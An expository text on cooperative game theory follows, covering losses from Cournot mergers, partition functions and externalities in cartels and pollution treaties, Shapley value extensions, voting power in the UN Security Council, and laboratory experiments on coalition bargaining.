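Firm 2 does worse in each successive row because its bargaining strength comes from the harm it can do. In equilibrium neither firm deliberately harms the other, so nobody has to believe a threat that would be costly to carry out.

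The cancellation also works with more firms, because any coalition and its complement act as two producers. Kohlberg and Neyman show that the threat-based value then divides the monopoly profit in layers. Suppose a third firm has a unit cost of 0.4, so the three firms' monopoly profits are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. All three firms share the first 0.09 equally, firms 1 and 2 share the next 0.07 equally, and firm 1 keeps the last 0.09. The three firms therefore receive 0.155, 0.065 and 0.03.

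### Two firms that lose by merging

Equilibrium profits are a natural basis for coalition values, but they create a difficulty when there are three firms. Suppose that m separate sellers produce at no cost. Each chooses its output q to maximise its profit (1 − R − q)q, where R is the others' total output and 1 − R − q is the price. The best q is (1 − R)/2, which equals the price. All the sellers therefore produce the same amount, so q = 1 − mq. This gives q = 1/(m + 1), and each seller earns 1/(m + 1)².

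Three separate firms earn 1/16 each. If two of them merge, two sellers remain and each earns 1/9. The merger lowers the merging firms' combined profit from 1/8 to 1/9 and raises the outsider's from 1/16 to 1/9.

The merger lowers the two firms' joint profit because the outsider expands when the merged firm cuts its output, as Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) explain in *Losses from Merger*. Before the merger each firm produces 1/4. The merged firm could go on producing 1/2, but if the outsider kept its output at 1/4, the merged firm would do best to cut its own to 3/8, and its profit would rise from 1/8 to 9/64. Because the outsider expands in response, both end up producing 1/3, and the merged firm earns only 1/9.

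The earlier proof that merging never lowers a maximin value relied on the merged coalition's ability to keep playing as its members did before. Here that option helps only if the merged firm can commit to it. If it could announce a binding output before the outsider chose, it would pick 1/2, the outsider would reply with 1/4, and the merged firm would earn 1/8, the same total its parts earned separately.

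With n identical firms, a merger of k of them is profitable only if 1/(n − k + 2)² is greater than k/(n + 1)². Salant and colleagues show that a merger always loses money if it includes less than 80 per cent of the firms. A merger of four firms out of five is exactly at this limit and breaks even, since the four earn a total of 1/9 with or without it. In an industry of twelve, the loss grows as the merger expands to seven firms, and only a merger of ten or more is profitable. A merger of the whole industry is always profitable.

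They did not conclude that real firms make this mistake. Real firms may not compete as Cournot assumed, or they may foresee the loss and not merge. Large enough cost savings can also make a merger profitable. The result depends, too, on firms competing in quantities. When firms sell slightly different goods and compete on price, a merged pair raises its prices and its rivals raise theirs in response, so the merger is profitable.

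Superadditivity can therefore fail when coalition values are equilibrium profits. Two firms are worth 1/16 each on their own, for a total of 1/8, but only 1/9 as a coalition.

### A value for every arrangement of the outsiders

A single firm is worth 1/16 if its two rivals are separate and 1/9 if they have merged. The characteristic function can assign the firm only one of these values. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the partition function, which can include both. A partition P divides all the players into separate coalitions, and the partition function assigns a value V(S; P) to each coalition S in each partition P that contains it. For three firms without costs, the values are as follows.

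| Partition | Value of each coalition in it |
|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/16 |
| A pair and a single firm | 1/9 |
| All three together | 1/4 |

The extra detail makes the description much longer. A game with three players takes ten numbers to describe instead of seven, not counting the empty coalition, and a game with ten players takes 562,595 instead of 1,023.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) follows standard usage in calling externalities positive if a coalition gains when outsiders merge and negative if it loses. A cartel that restricts output creates positive externalities, because its rivals benefit from the higher price. A research alliance that lowers its members' costs can create negative externalities for the firms it leaves out.

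### Do the outsiders stay apart or merge?

A group considering leaving the grand coalition has to guess what the others will do. Two common guesses are called the gamma and delta rules, and *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) traces both to a 1983 paper by Hart and Mordecai Kurz. Under the gamma rule, the outsiders stay separate and each maximizes its own profit. Under the delta rule, they merge into a single coalition that maximizes its total profit. (This delta is unrelated to δ(S) in the difference game.) Maximin also assumes that the outsiders unite, but that their only aim is to harm the group.

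Whether the three firms' core is empty depends on this guess. Under the gamma rule, a single firm is worth 1/16 and a pair 1/9. An equal split of the monopoly profit gives each firm 1/12 and each pair 1/6, so no firm or pair gains by leaving, and the core is not empty. Under the delta rule, each firm expects to earn 1/9 by leaving. Keeping all three would take 1/3, but the monopoly profit is only 1/4, so the core is empty.

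The same contrast appears in larger markets. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proves that the gamma rule gives a non-empty core for any number of firms, even with different costs, under standard assumptions about costs and demand. He infers that the industry will become a monopoly unless the law prevents it. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* finds that under the delta rule, a cartel of the whole industry is stable only if the firms are few, demand is fairly low or costs differ a lot. With unit costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the firms could earn 0.16, 0.04 and about 0.004 by leaving alone. A division of 0.18, 0.055 and 0.015 gives each firm more than that, and gives each pair more than it could earn by leaving together.

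A group could also assign probabilities to the outsiders' responses. In *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011), firms cannot predict which coalitions their rivals will form, so they treat every possibility as equally likely. A lone firm among three identical ones then expects the average of 1/16 and 1/9, which is 25/288. The three firms' expected profits add up to about 0.26, more than the 1/4 they would earn by merging, so the core is empty. If each firm instead thinks that its rivals will stay together with probability p, the core of this market is non-empty exactly when p is at most 3/7.

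### The gamma rule and pollution treaties

The best-known argument for the gamma rule concerns pollution that crosses borders. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler had applied a maximin approach to acid rain and set no limit on how much a hostile country could emit. A country that left an agreement would face unlimited damage, so every efficient agreement was in the core, and Mäler concluded that the core was useless for analyzing acid rain.

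In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) question why the remaining countries would pollute their own air to punish a group that leaves. They also reject the assumption that the others would keep their emissions unchanged, since each would want to adjust. They assume instead that if a group S leaves, its members choose the emissions that are best for S and every other country chooses what is best for itself, with each choice a best reply to the others.

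They then construct a treaty that no group of countries would want to leave. Emissions fall to the efficient level, and the countries share the total cost of the reduction, making payments to one another if necessary. Each country's share of the cost equals its share of the total harm that one more unit of pollution would do. The proof covers countries that differ from one another if damage rises in proportion to pollution, identical countries under more general assumptions about damage, and some cases in between.

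Chander and Tulkens add that the gamma rule assumes the worst case for S, because outsiders who formed coalitions of their own instead of staying separate would pollute less and generally leave S better off. But a treaty that deters countries from leaving only when they expect the worst will fail if one of them is more hopeful.

### Why would the others break up?

The main objection concerns the countries that a deserter leaves behind. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, sets it out with three identical countries. A country that emits e produces √e, and its payoff is √e + 1/4 minus the total emissions of all three.

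| Who signs the treaty | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| Two countries | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| All three | 1/3 | – |

A country that leaves the three-country treaty gives up 1/3. It gets 0 if the other two then abandon the treaty and 3/8 if they keep it, so it gains from leaving only if they keep it. The other two earn 1/8 each by keeping the treaty and 0 by abandoning it, so they seem certain to keep it. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco assumed they would, and concluded that only small agreements could last.

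Chander replies that the two countries would give up the 1/8 if that led to a full treaty. He imagines negotiations that repeat until some treaty takes effect. If everyone expects all three to sign in the next round, the two can refuse 1/8 now and get 1/3 later. Refusing is worthwhile if they value a payoff one round ahead at more than 3/8 of the same payoff now. The threat to break up is then credible, and no country gains by staying out.

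The argument is valid, but it depends on what the countries expect. If everybody expects country 3 to refuse in every round, countries 1 and 2 gain nothing by waiting, however patient they are, so they sign at once and country 3 gets its 3/8. Chander sets such outcomes aside because identical countries choosing independently have no way to agree on which of them stays out. Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to pollution, so this reason is weaker outside the model.

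The practical evidence is mixed. Chander cites the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which cannot come into force until every current and potential nuclear power has joined. He also asks whether the other signatories of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would abandon it after the United States refused to take part. They did not, and it took effect in February 2005.

The objection has less force in a small Cournot market, because of the merger result. If one of three firms leaves the cartel, the other two earn 1/9 between them by staying merged and 1/8 by splitting up, so it is in their own interest to split up, as the gamma rule assumes. With n identical firms, the remaining n − 1 earn more by splitting up completely if n is three or four, and the same either way if n is five. From six firms upwards they earn more by staying merged, and the deserter then earns 1/9, far more than an equal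 share of the monopoly profit.

Eric Maskin drew a pessimistic conclusion from an example with a public good, which people can enjoy without having paid for it. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 12, players 1 and 3 are worth 13, players 2 and 3 are worth 14, and all three are worth 24. A player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, and if nobody cooperates everybody gets 0. Player 1 first decides whether to join player 2, and player 3 arrives afterwards. If player 1 refuses, the two compete for player 3. Player 1 will offer player 3 at most 4, because the pair would earn 13 and player 1 can get 9 by staying out. Player 2 can win by matching that offer, which leaves player 2 with 10 of the pair's 14 and player 1 with 9 as a free rider. If player 1 had joined player 2, player 2 would have needed 10 and player 3 would have needed 9 to stay, leaving only 5 for player 1. So player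 1 refuses, and the players earn 23 in total instead of 24.

This depends on player 1 being able to refuse permanently. Otherwise player 3 may turn down player 2 in the hope of becoming the free rider, and all three may wait for someone else to cooperate.

### The Shapley value with externalities

The gamma and delta rules each turn a partition function back into a characteristic function, so the Shapley formula applies. In Maskin's example, both rules give the three players Shapley values of 7.5, 8 and 8.5. A lone player is worth 0 under one rule and 9 under the other, but this difference is the same for all three players, so it doesn't affect the division.

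Suppose that only player 3 can enjoy the good without contributing, so players 1 and 2 get 0 when they stay out. The division now depends on the guess about what outsiders will do.

| What a lone player expects the other two to do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay apart | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Either, with equal probability | 6.75 | 7.25 | 10 |
| Cooperate | 6 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

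Shapley's axioms do not settle which row is right. Every fixed probability gives an efficient, symmetric and additive rule for three players. Each of these rules also gives nothing to a player who earns nothing and whose choice of coalition never affects anyone else. The axioms determined a single division when each coalition had one value, and a partition function has more numbers to weigh. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, cite nine papers that extend the Shapley value in different ways. The rule in which outsiders always stay apart is the externality-free value, a name due to Geoffroy de Clippel and Serrano. (For Maskin's original example, Casajus and colleagues report its payoffs as 43/6, 44/6 and 45/6, but these add up to 22 and not 24. The correct figures are 7.5, 8 and 8.5.)

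They defend a rule that Barry Feldman proposed in 1996 and that Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein characterised in 2007. The rule takes a weighted average of a coalition's value over all the ways the outsiders could group themselves, then applies the Shapley formula to these averages. The weights are the probabilities of each grouping if the outsiders arrive one at a time. Each newcomer either picks one of the outsiders already there and joins its group, or stays alone, and all these choices are equally likely. Two outsiders end up together with probability 1/2, which gives the middle row of the table. Three outsiders all end up together with probability 1/3 and all apart with probability 1/6, and each of the three ways to form a pair and a single has probability 1/6.

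Casajus and colleagues proved in November 2025 that this averaging rule is the only efficient one that meets Myerson's condition of balanced contributions, under which any two players lose equally from each other's departure. With externalities, it is not obvious what game remains after a player leaves, because that player can still affect the others. They assume that the departed player is equally likely to stay alone or to join any particular remaining outsider in that outsider's group. If firm 4 drops out of a four-firm cartel, the other three are worth 1/9 together instead of 1/4, because firm 4 is still selling.

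In the modified public-good example, suppose player 1 leaves. Player 3 alone then expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5, player 2 alone expects 0, and together they are worth 14. Player 3 gets 4.5 plus half of the remaining 9.5, which is 9.25. If player 3 leaves instead, players 1 and 2 share 12 equally, so player 1 gets 6. Under the averaging rule, player 3's payoff falls from 10 to 9.25 and player 1's falls from 6.75 to 6, so each loses 0.75 when the other leaves.

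They also characterise the rule by consistency, which requires that when a player takes their payoff and leaves the bargaining, the others get the same as before in a suitably adjusted game. In one version, the departing player joins one of the others at random, and whoever gains that player's help must pay them their due. The averaging rule is again the only one that satisfies consistency, efficiency and an equal split of the surplus between two players.

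The uniqueness results depend on where a departed player is assumed to go. If that player always stays alone, efficiency and balanced contributions lead to the externality-free value instead. Casajus and colleagues had argued for equal chances in a 2024 paper, using the potential that Hart and Mas-Colell assigned to each game. For ordinary games, the potential equals the expected total value of the coalitions when the players divide into groups at random. Casajus and colleagues showed that only the equal-chance assumption preserves this interpretation in games with externalities.

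## Votes in the UN Security Council: testing whether a game is constant-sum

The value of a cartel depended on a guess about what its rivals would do, but in a vote the rules determine the values. A coalition with enough votes to pass a proposal is worth 1, and any other coalition is worth 0. Game theorists call such a game simple if the grand coalition wins and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Three-player majority voting is a simple game, and so is the glove market, where player 1 wins with either of the others. A simple game is superadditive exactly when no two coalitions with no members in common can both win, because two such coalitions would be worth 2 separately but only 1 together.

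### Nine votes and no veto

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes for any decision. Non-procedural decisions also require "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any permanent member can defeat such a draft by voting against it. In the usual model, a coalition wins if it contains all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. Any two winning coalitions share the permanent members, so the game is superadditive.

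This model leaves out abstention. A draft can pass with nine votes even if a permanent member abstains, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, report that France was the only permanent member to vote for that resolution. In 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344 with ten votes, none of them from a permanent member. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, complain that nearly all the literature on voting power allows only yes and no votes, and so misrepresents the Council.

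The yes-or-no model is still exact. It gives a coalition the value 1 if its members can pass a draft even when every outsider votes against it, which is the maximin assumption again. If outsiders always abstained, any nine members could pass a draft, and the fifteen members would be interchangeable.

### The member who turns defeat into victory

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed using the Shapley value to measure power in voting bodies. In a simple game, a player adds either 0 or 1 to a coalition's value, so the player's Shapley value is the share of arrival orders in which that player is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one. This share is called the Shapley–Shubik index.

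An elected member is pivotal only in ninth place, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. Those three can be chosen in 84 ways. Any particular group of eight comes immediately before our member in 8! × 6!/15! = 1/45,045 of the orders. The index is therefore

- 84/45,045 ≈ 0.0019 for each elected member,
- (1 − 10 × 84/45,045)/5 ≈ 0.196 for each permanent member.

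A permanent member's index is about 105 times an elected member's, and the five permanent members together hold 98.1% of the total. Every division in the core gives the elected members nothing, because the other fourteen members can pass a draft without any one elected member. The core includes every way of splitting the whole 1 among the permanent members, because no coalition can win without all five.

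### When neither side can act

A simple game is constant-sum if exactly one camp wins however the players divide into two. Three-player majority voting is constant-sum because one side always has at least two votes. Four-player majority voting is not, because the players can split two against two, and then neither pair wins. Giving one player a casting vote makes the four-player game constant-sum. That player then wins with any one partner and loses only to the other three together. The Shapley value changes from 1/4 for each player to 1/2 for the player with the casting vote and 1/6 for each of the others.

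The Council fails the test badly. The United States cannot pass a draft alone, and the other fourteen members cannot pass one over its veto, so

v({US}) + v(N∖{US}) = 0 + 0, while v(N) = 1.

A recent vote had the same result. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, reports eleven votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The eleven could not pass the draft over the vetoes, and the other four members were short of the nine votes needed to pass anything themselves.

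Deadlock is also the usual case. A winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members, so 848 of the Council's 32,768 coalitions win. The fifteen members can divide into two camps in 16,384 ways, and in about 95% of these neither camp can pass anything. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, concluded that the rules had nearly immobilised the Council from the start, and that enlarging it had made matters worse. The Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965. Under the old rule, which required seven votes including the permanent five, 57 of 2,048 coalitions won, or 2.8%, compared with 2.6% now.

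Some games outside voting are constant-sum. *On the Shapley value of liability games* (Csóka, Illés and Solymosi, 2021) studies an insolvent firm that pays the creditors in its own coalition first and gives the others whatever is left. Suppose the firm has 10 and owes 6 to one creditor and 8 to another. A coalition of the firm and the first creditor is worth 6, which leaves 4 for the second. A coalition of the firm and the second creditor is worth 8, which leaves 2 for the first. The two creditors together are worth 10, and the firm alone is worth 0. In every case, the values of the coalition and the remaining players add up to 10. The Shapley value gives the creditors 10/3 and 16/3. The firm keeps 4/3, because each creditor would give up something to be paid first.

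### What a coalition can block

Deadlock arises when a coalition can stop the others without being able to act itself. The dual game measures this power to stop:

v\*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S).

In a simple game, v\*(S) is 1 exactly when the members outside S cannot win on their own. For the Council, this means that S contains a permanent member or at least seven elected ones, since without those seven only three elected members remain, too few to pass a draft. The dual v\* need not be superadditive. China and France can each block a draft alone, so superadditivity would require v\*({China, France}) to be at least 2, but it is 1.

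A game is constant-sum exactly when it equals its dual. The dual gives each coalition S the value v(N) − v(N∖S), and setting this equal to v(S) for every S gives the constant-sum identity, v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N). In a constant-sum voting body, any coalition that can block the others' proposals can also pass its own.

The Shapley value is the same for a game and its dual, even when the two games differ as much as they do for the Council. Suppose player i joins a coalition S. In the dual, i adds

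v\*(S ∪ {i}) − v\*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i})).

The right-hand side is what i adds, in the original game, to the players who arrive after i. This is i's contribution when everybody arrives in the reverse order, so the two averages are equal. The same reversal linked the Shapley value to the threat-based value.

The elected members illustrate the proof. An elected member completes a blocking coalition only when it arrives seventh, after six other elected members. There are again 84 possible groups of six, and each group arrives immediately before that member in 6! × 8!/15! of the orders, the same fraction as before.

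By additivity, the average of v and v\* has the same Shapley value as v, and it is always constant-sum. For the Council, this average gives a coalition 1 if it can pass a draft, 0 if the outsiders can, and 1/2 if neither side can. The Shapley value is therefore the same as if every deadlock counted as a draw.

Coleman wanted to separate the power to start action from the power to prevent it, a distinction the Shapley–Shubik index does not make. For example, all 848 winning coalitions in the Council would fail if the United States left, but only 848 of the 31,920 losing coalitions, or 2.7%, would win if it joined.

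### Do the axioms still pick out one rule?

Shapley's uniqueness proof uses many games that no voting rule could produce. Additivity does not constrain how a rule treats two simple games, because their sum gives the grand coalition 2 and so is not a simple game. The other axioms alone do not determine a unique value. For example, a rule could give each player 1/3 in the glove market and follow the Shapley–Shubik index in every other simple game, and it would still be efficient, treat interchangeable players alike and give null players nothing.

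Dubey (1975) showed in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* that the axioms single out the Shapley value on the class of all games whose values are 0 or 1, including games in which a winning coalition can lose by gaining members. They no longer do so if we require winning coalitions to stay winning when they gain members, or require the game to be superadditive. Dubey restored uniqueness by replacing additivity with an axiom now called transfer. From two simple games v and w, we can make one game in which a coalition wins if it wins in v or in w, and another in which it must win in both. Transfer requires a player's power in the two new games to have the same total as the player's power in v and w.

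In the glove market, let v be the game that a coalition wins if it contains players 1 and 2, and w the game that it wins if it contains players 1 and 3. A coalition wins the glove market if it wins v or w, and it wins both only if it contains all three players. The transfer axiom therefore gives the same sum as the dividends did, and player 1 again gets 2/3. The same calculation works for any simple game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition.

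Malawski objected that the transfer axiom was mathematically convenient but had no natural interpretation. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, give it one: if the same losing coalitions become winning in two different games, each player's power changes by the same amount in both. They also show that efficiency can be replaced by the weaker condition that nobody gains power unless somebody else loses some, provided that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount.

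In *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, Abe (2026) needs the transfer axiom only for games without a veto player, provided that a rule also gives the same answer for a game and its dual. The Council has veto players but its dual has none, and the same is true of every game with a veto player except a dictatorship. The second requirement therefore extends transfer to these games. But anyone who shares Coleman's view that blocking and acting are different powers will reject the requirement that a game and its dual get the same answer.

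Shapley's proof does not carry over directly to constant-sum games, because it uses unanimity games. Those that need two or more players are not constant-sum, since both sides get 0 if the required players are split. Khmelnitskaya (2003) proved in *Shapley value for constant-sum games* that the Shapley value is still the only one that satisfies Young's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Shapley's own axioms also determine it uniquely, a result that Csóka and colleagues credit to Kohlberg and Neyman. Wang, van den Brink and colleagues (2019) prove the same in *The α-constant-sum games* for a family of games in which the values of a coalition and its complement add up to a fixed fraction of v(N).

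The repair is to average the unanimity game on each coalition T with its dual. The resulting game is constant-sum and gives a coalition 1 if it contains all of T, 1/2 if it contains only some of T, and 0 if it contains none. Players outside T still add nothing and the members of T are still interchangeable, so the axioms give each member of T an equal share. A constant-sum game equals the average of itself and its dual, so if we write it as a sum of unanimity games and average each one with its dual, the averaged games add up to the original game. Additivity then determines the payoffs.

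### Random orders or coin tosses?

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a rival index in 1965. It measures how often a member's vote would decide the result if every other member voted by coin toss. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) applies it to the Council. The other fourteen members can vote in 16,384 ways, and a permanent member is decisive in 848 of them and an elected member in 84. The ratio is about 10 to 1, compared with 105 to 1 under the Shapley value. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, adds the Deegan–Packel index, which counts only winning coalitions that need every member and gives a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

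The two better-known indices even disagree about whether the enlargement of 1965 helped an elected member.

| | Eleven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, permanent member | 0.1974 | 0.1963 |
| Shapley–Shubik, elected member | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| Banzhaf, permanent member | 0.0557 | 0.0518 |
| Banzhaf, elected member | 0.0049 | 0.0051 |

The members' Shapley–Shubik indices must add up to 1, so adding four members reduces each existing member's share, although the elected members' combined share rises from 1.3% to 1.9%. Einy and Haimanko warn that fixing the total can invalidate comparisons between games.

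The main objection to the Shapley–Shubik index is that countries do not join a coalition one at a time in random order, and nothing makes all orders equally likely. Its defenders can answer that the orders are only a way of calculating. Suppose each member votes yes with the same probability p, and p itself is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that an elected member's vote decides the result is then

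84 × ∫₀¹ p⁸(1 − p)⁶ dp = 84/45,045,

which is the Shapley–Shubik index again. Banzhaf's index instead fixes p at 1/2. The choice is therefore between two assumptions about how much members tend to agree. With p unknown, all fourteen others vote yes with probability 1/15, and a permanent member can then still defeat the draft while an elected member cannot. Under coin tosses this happens once in 16,384 votes. That is why the permanent members' advantage is so much larger on the first assumption.

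Neither assumption describes the Council well. About 2.6% of drafts would pass if members voted by coin toss, and about 16% with an unknown p, whereas the Council adopts dozens of resolutions a year, partly because sponsors negotiate before they call a vote. Shapley and Shubik meant their measure to be *a priori*, describing the rules regardless of what the members want.

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) distinguishes influence over the outcome, which the Banzhaf index measures, from an expected share of a prize, which the Shapley–Shubik index is usually understood to measure. The Banzhaf index fits the Council better because a resolution on sanctions or peacekeeping is not a prize of 1 that the winning coalition divides. The Shapley–Shubik index is better suited to a parliament in which the winning parties share out a fixed number of ministries.

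## What people did when they played coalition games in the laboratory

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices describe voting rules, so a council that behaves differently does not refute them. A stronger claim is that coalition values predict which coalitions form and how their members split the gain. Experimenters test this by giving people a list of coalition values and real money to divide, then watching what they do.

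### Talk around a table at RAND

In 1952 Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering ran a series of coalition games at the RAND Corporation. They published the results in 1954, and de Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020) counts their paper among the earliest in experimental economics. The games were constant-sum. Most had four players, and others had five or seven. Each player knew the coalition values, and the group talked freely about who would join whom and on what terms.

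Larger coalitions usually grew out of pairs. The original partners tended to split their gain equally, then pressed for a bigger share from anybody who joined later. Much depended on things that a characteristic function leaves out, including the players' personalities and where they sat around the table (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022, *An experiment on the Nash program*). Talkative players got into coalitions more often, and seating mattered most in the seven-player game.

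The players did not treat strategically equivalent games alike. They looked for coalitions with large positive values and often overlooked those with negative values, even when joining one would have reduced their losses. For example, if each player in the matching game must pay a fee of 2 before play, a single player is worth −3, a pair −3 and all three together −6. Two players still gain 3 by joining, because they lose 3 between them instead of 3 each. But the fee lowers the pair's value from 1 to −3, so players looking for positive values may overlook this coalition.

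According to a passage from *A Beautiful Mind*, Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, reproduced in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), the results undermined the designers' remaining confidence in game theory, and Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction. That was a harsh verdict to draw from a small experiment in which the same few people played together repeatedly. The experimenters suspected that the players treated a run of games as one long game.

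### A strong player, a middling one and a weak one

Later experimenters have mostly seated people at separate computers and reshuffled the groups between games. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, had 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three. Any player could propose a coalition and a division of its value at any time, and everyone in the group saw the proposal. A coalition formed once all its members had agreed. If no coalition formed within five minutes, all three players earned nothing.

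Each student played ten games, for a total of 1,200 bargains. A single player was always worth 0 and the grand coalition 120, but the values of the pairs varied. Five of the games were as follows.

| Game | A and B | A and C | B and C | Core | Shapley value of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 90 | empty | 46.7, 41.7, 31.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 70 | empty | 48.3, 38.3, 33.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 90 | 50 | only 70, 30, 20 | 55, 35, 30 |
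| 8 | 90 | 70 | 50 | many divisions | 50, 40, 30 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 30 | many, including 40, 40, 40 | 50, 40, 30 |

The players formed the grand coalition in 367 of the 1,200 bargains, or 31%. A joined with C alone in 265 and with B alone in nearly all the others, so B and C hardly ever left A out.

Groups formed the grand coalition more often when the game had a nonempty core, and more often still when the core was large. In game 10 almost every group did so. The Shapley value does not predict this, since it is the same in games 8 and 10. The empty core may not be the only reason groups formed the grand coalition less often in games without a core. In four of those five games, A and B could earn the whole 120 by themselves, so they lost nothing by leaving C out.

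C often outbid B for A's partnership. In 242 of the 265 coalitions of A and C, A received more than it would have from an equal split with B. The excluded player in the matching game could always make such an offer, and in this game B could usually reply with a better one, until somebody accepted.

A's strength in these games was real, because B and C could earn only between 30 and 90 without A. Strength that is only apparent can hurt a player. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) found in a laboratory and on two online platforms that the others often leave out the bargainer with the most resources. Suppose three people hold 4, 3 and 2 votes and need 5 to win a prize. Any two of them can win, so the coalition values are the same as in majority voting and the Shapley value gives each person a third. Yet the extra votes change what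 people think they deserve, and Wissink and colleagues observed that strong bargainers claim larger shares. Weak bargainers expect this and turn to each other from the start.

In a 2008 experiment by Maria Montero and others, cited by Chessa and colleagues, participants proposed and voted on ways to divide a fixed budget. Adding a voter could, oddly, increase the power of an existing member. Judging by the Banzhaf index, this also seems to have happened to the elected members of the Security Council when it was enlarged in 1965.

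### Equal shares

When Shinoda and Funaki's students formed the grand coalition, they split the 120 equally in 148 of 367 cases, or 40%. In another 115 cases, A and B got the same and C got less. In only 73 cases, or 20%, did A get more than B and B more than C, which is the order of the Shapley values in all ten games. Equal splits were especially common in the early rounds, before the students had learned to weigh what each player could earn elsewhere.

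Reinhard Selten, the German economist, had proposed a weaker version of the core that takes this habit into account. A division belongs to the equal division core if no coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its value equally. All ten games have such divisions, even those with an empty core. Most agreements outside the equal division core were ones that the least valuable pair could improve on. If the players of game 5 agree on 55, 33 and 32, for example, B and C could leave and take 35 each, but groups tended to ignore this option because their pair was worth the least.

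Each point was worth only 3 yen, about 2 US cents, so the 10-point difference between A's Shapley value and an equal share in game 10 came to about 20 cents. A student might well give that up to avoid an argument. Groups also formed the grand coalition more often when they could exchange messages, particularly if the same three people stayed together throughout.

Nash, Nagel, Selten and colleagues (2012) had already tested the same ten games under quite different rules in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*. Three players voted on which of them should act for all. The chosen player, called the agent, then divided the money, and the others could not refuse. Each group played 40 rounds.

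This method was quite successful in getting players to earn all they could together. In a single round, a strong agent often divided the money roughly according to the Shapley value and the nucleolus. (The nucleolus is the division that makes the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible, then the next least satisfied, and so on.) But over all the rounds, equal division was the best predictor of payoffs for about 80% of groups. Selfish agents tended to lose later votes, and the other players retaliated by demanding more when their turn came.

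Most groups left somebody out when players could make offers freely, but they usually formed the grand coalition when they elected an agent. The coalition values were the same in both experiments, so they cannot explain this difference. We also cannot infer from the agency experiment how people would behave in a single encounter, when nobody has to worry about the next vote.

### Procedures built to yield the Shapley value

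An experimenter can choose rules under which self-interested players should receive their Shapley values on average. One example is the procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a rejected proposer leaves the game. Eyal Winter devised another in 1994. A player chosen at random states how much they want for joining any coalition, then names the next player to speak. Once a coalition's value covers its members' demands, the latest speaker can form it. Its members leave with what they asked for, and the others continue without them.

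Suppose three players are worth 10, 20 and 20 alone. Player 1 and either other player are worth 50 together, players 2 and 3 are worth 60 together, and all three are worth 100. If player 1 goes first, player 1 can get 40 under either procedure, because the others can earn only 60 without player 1. In Winter's procedure, player 2 then demands 40, leaving player 3 the 20 that player 3 could earn alone. In the other procedure, player 1 offers 30 each to players 2 and 3. Averaged over all orders, both procedures give the players their Shapley values of 26.67, 36.67 and 36.67.

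Chessa and colleagues tested both procedures on 176 students at Osaka University, using four games with four players each. All four games are convex. The players should form the grand coalition in every game except game 2, where player 1 adds nothing to any coalition, so the others can do equally well without that player.

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues later recruited another 344 students and dropped most of the rules (*An experimental Nash program*, 2025). Players could make and revise offers or demands whenever they liked for at least five minutes, and half the groups could chat. The table combines the four games and counts the coalition of players 2, 3 and 4 in game 2 as a success.

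| Procedure | Bargains | Grand coalition formed |
|---|---|---|
| Demands in turn (Winter) | 192 | 40% |
| Offers in turn (Hart and Mas-Colell) | 160 | 62% |
| Free demands, no chat | 176 | 70% |
| Free demands, chat | 168 | 76% |
| Free offers, no chat | 176 | 69% |
| Free offers, chat | 168 | 79% |

Players formed the grand coalition least often under the two procedures that were meant to guarantee it. When players made demands in turn, the grand coalition usually failed because some of them formed a smaller coalition before the fourth player had made a demand. The advantage of free bargaining varied by game, and in games 2 and 4 free offers did not do better than offers in turn by a statistically significant margin.

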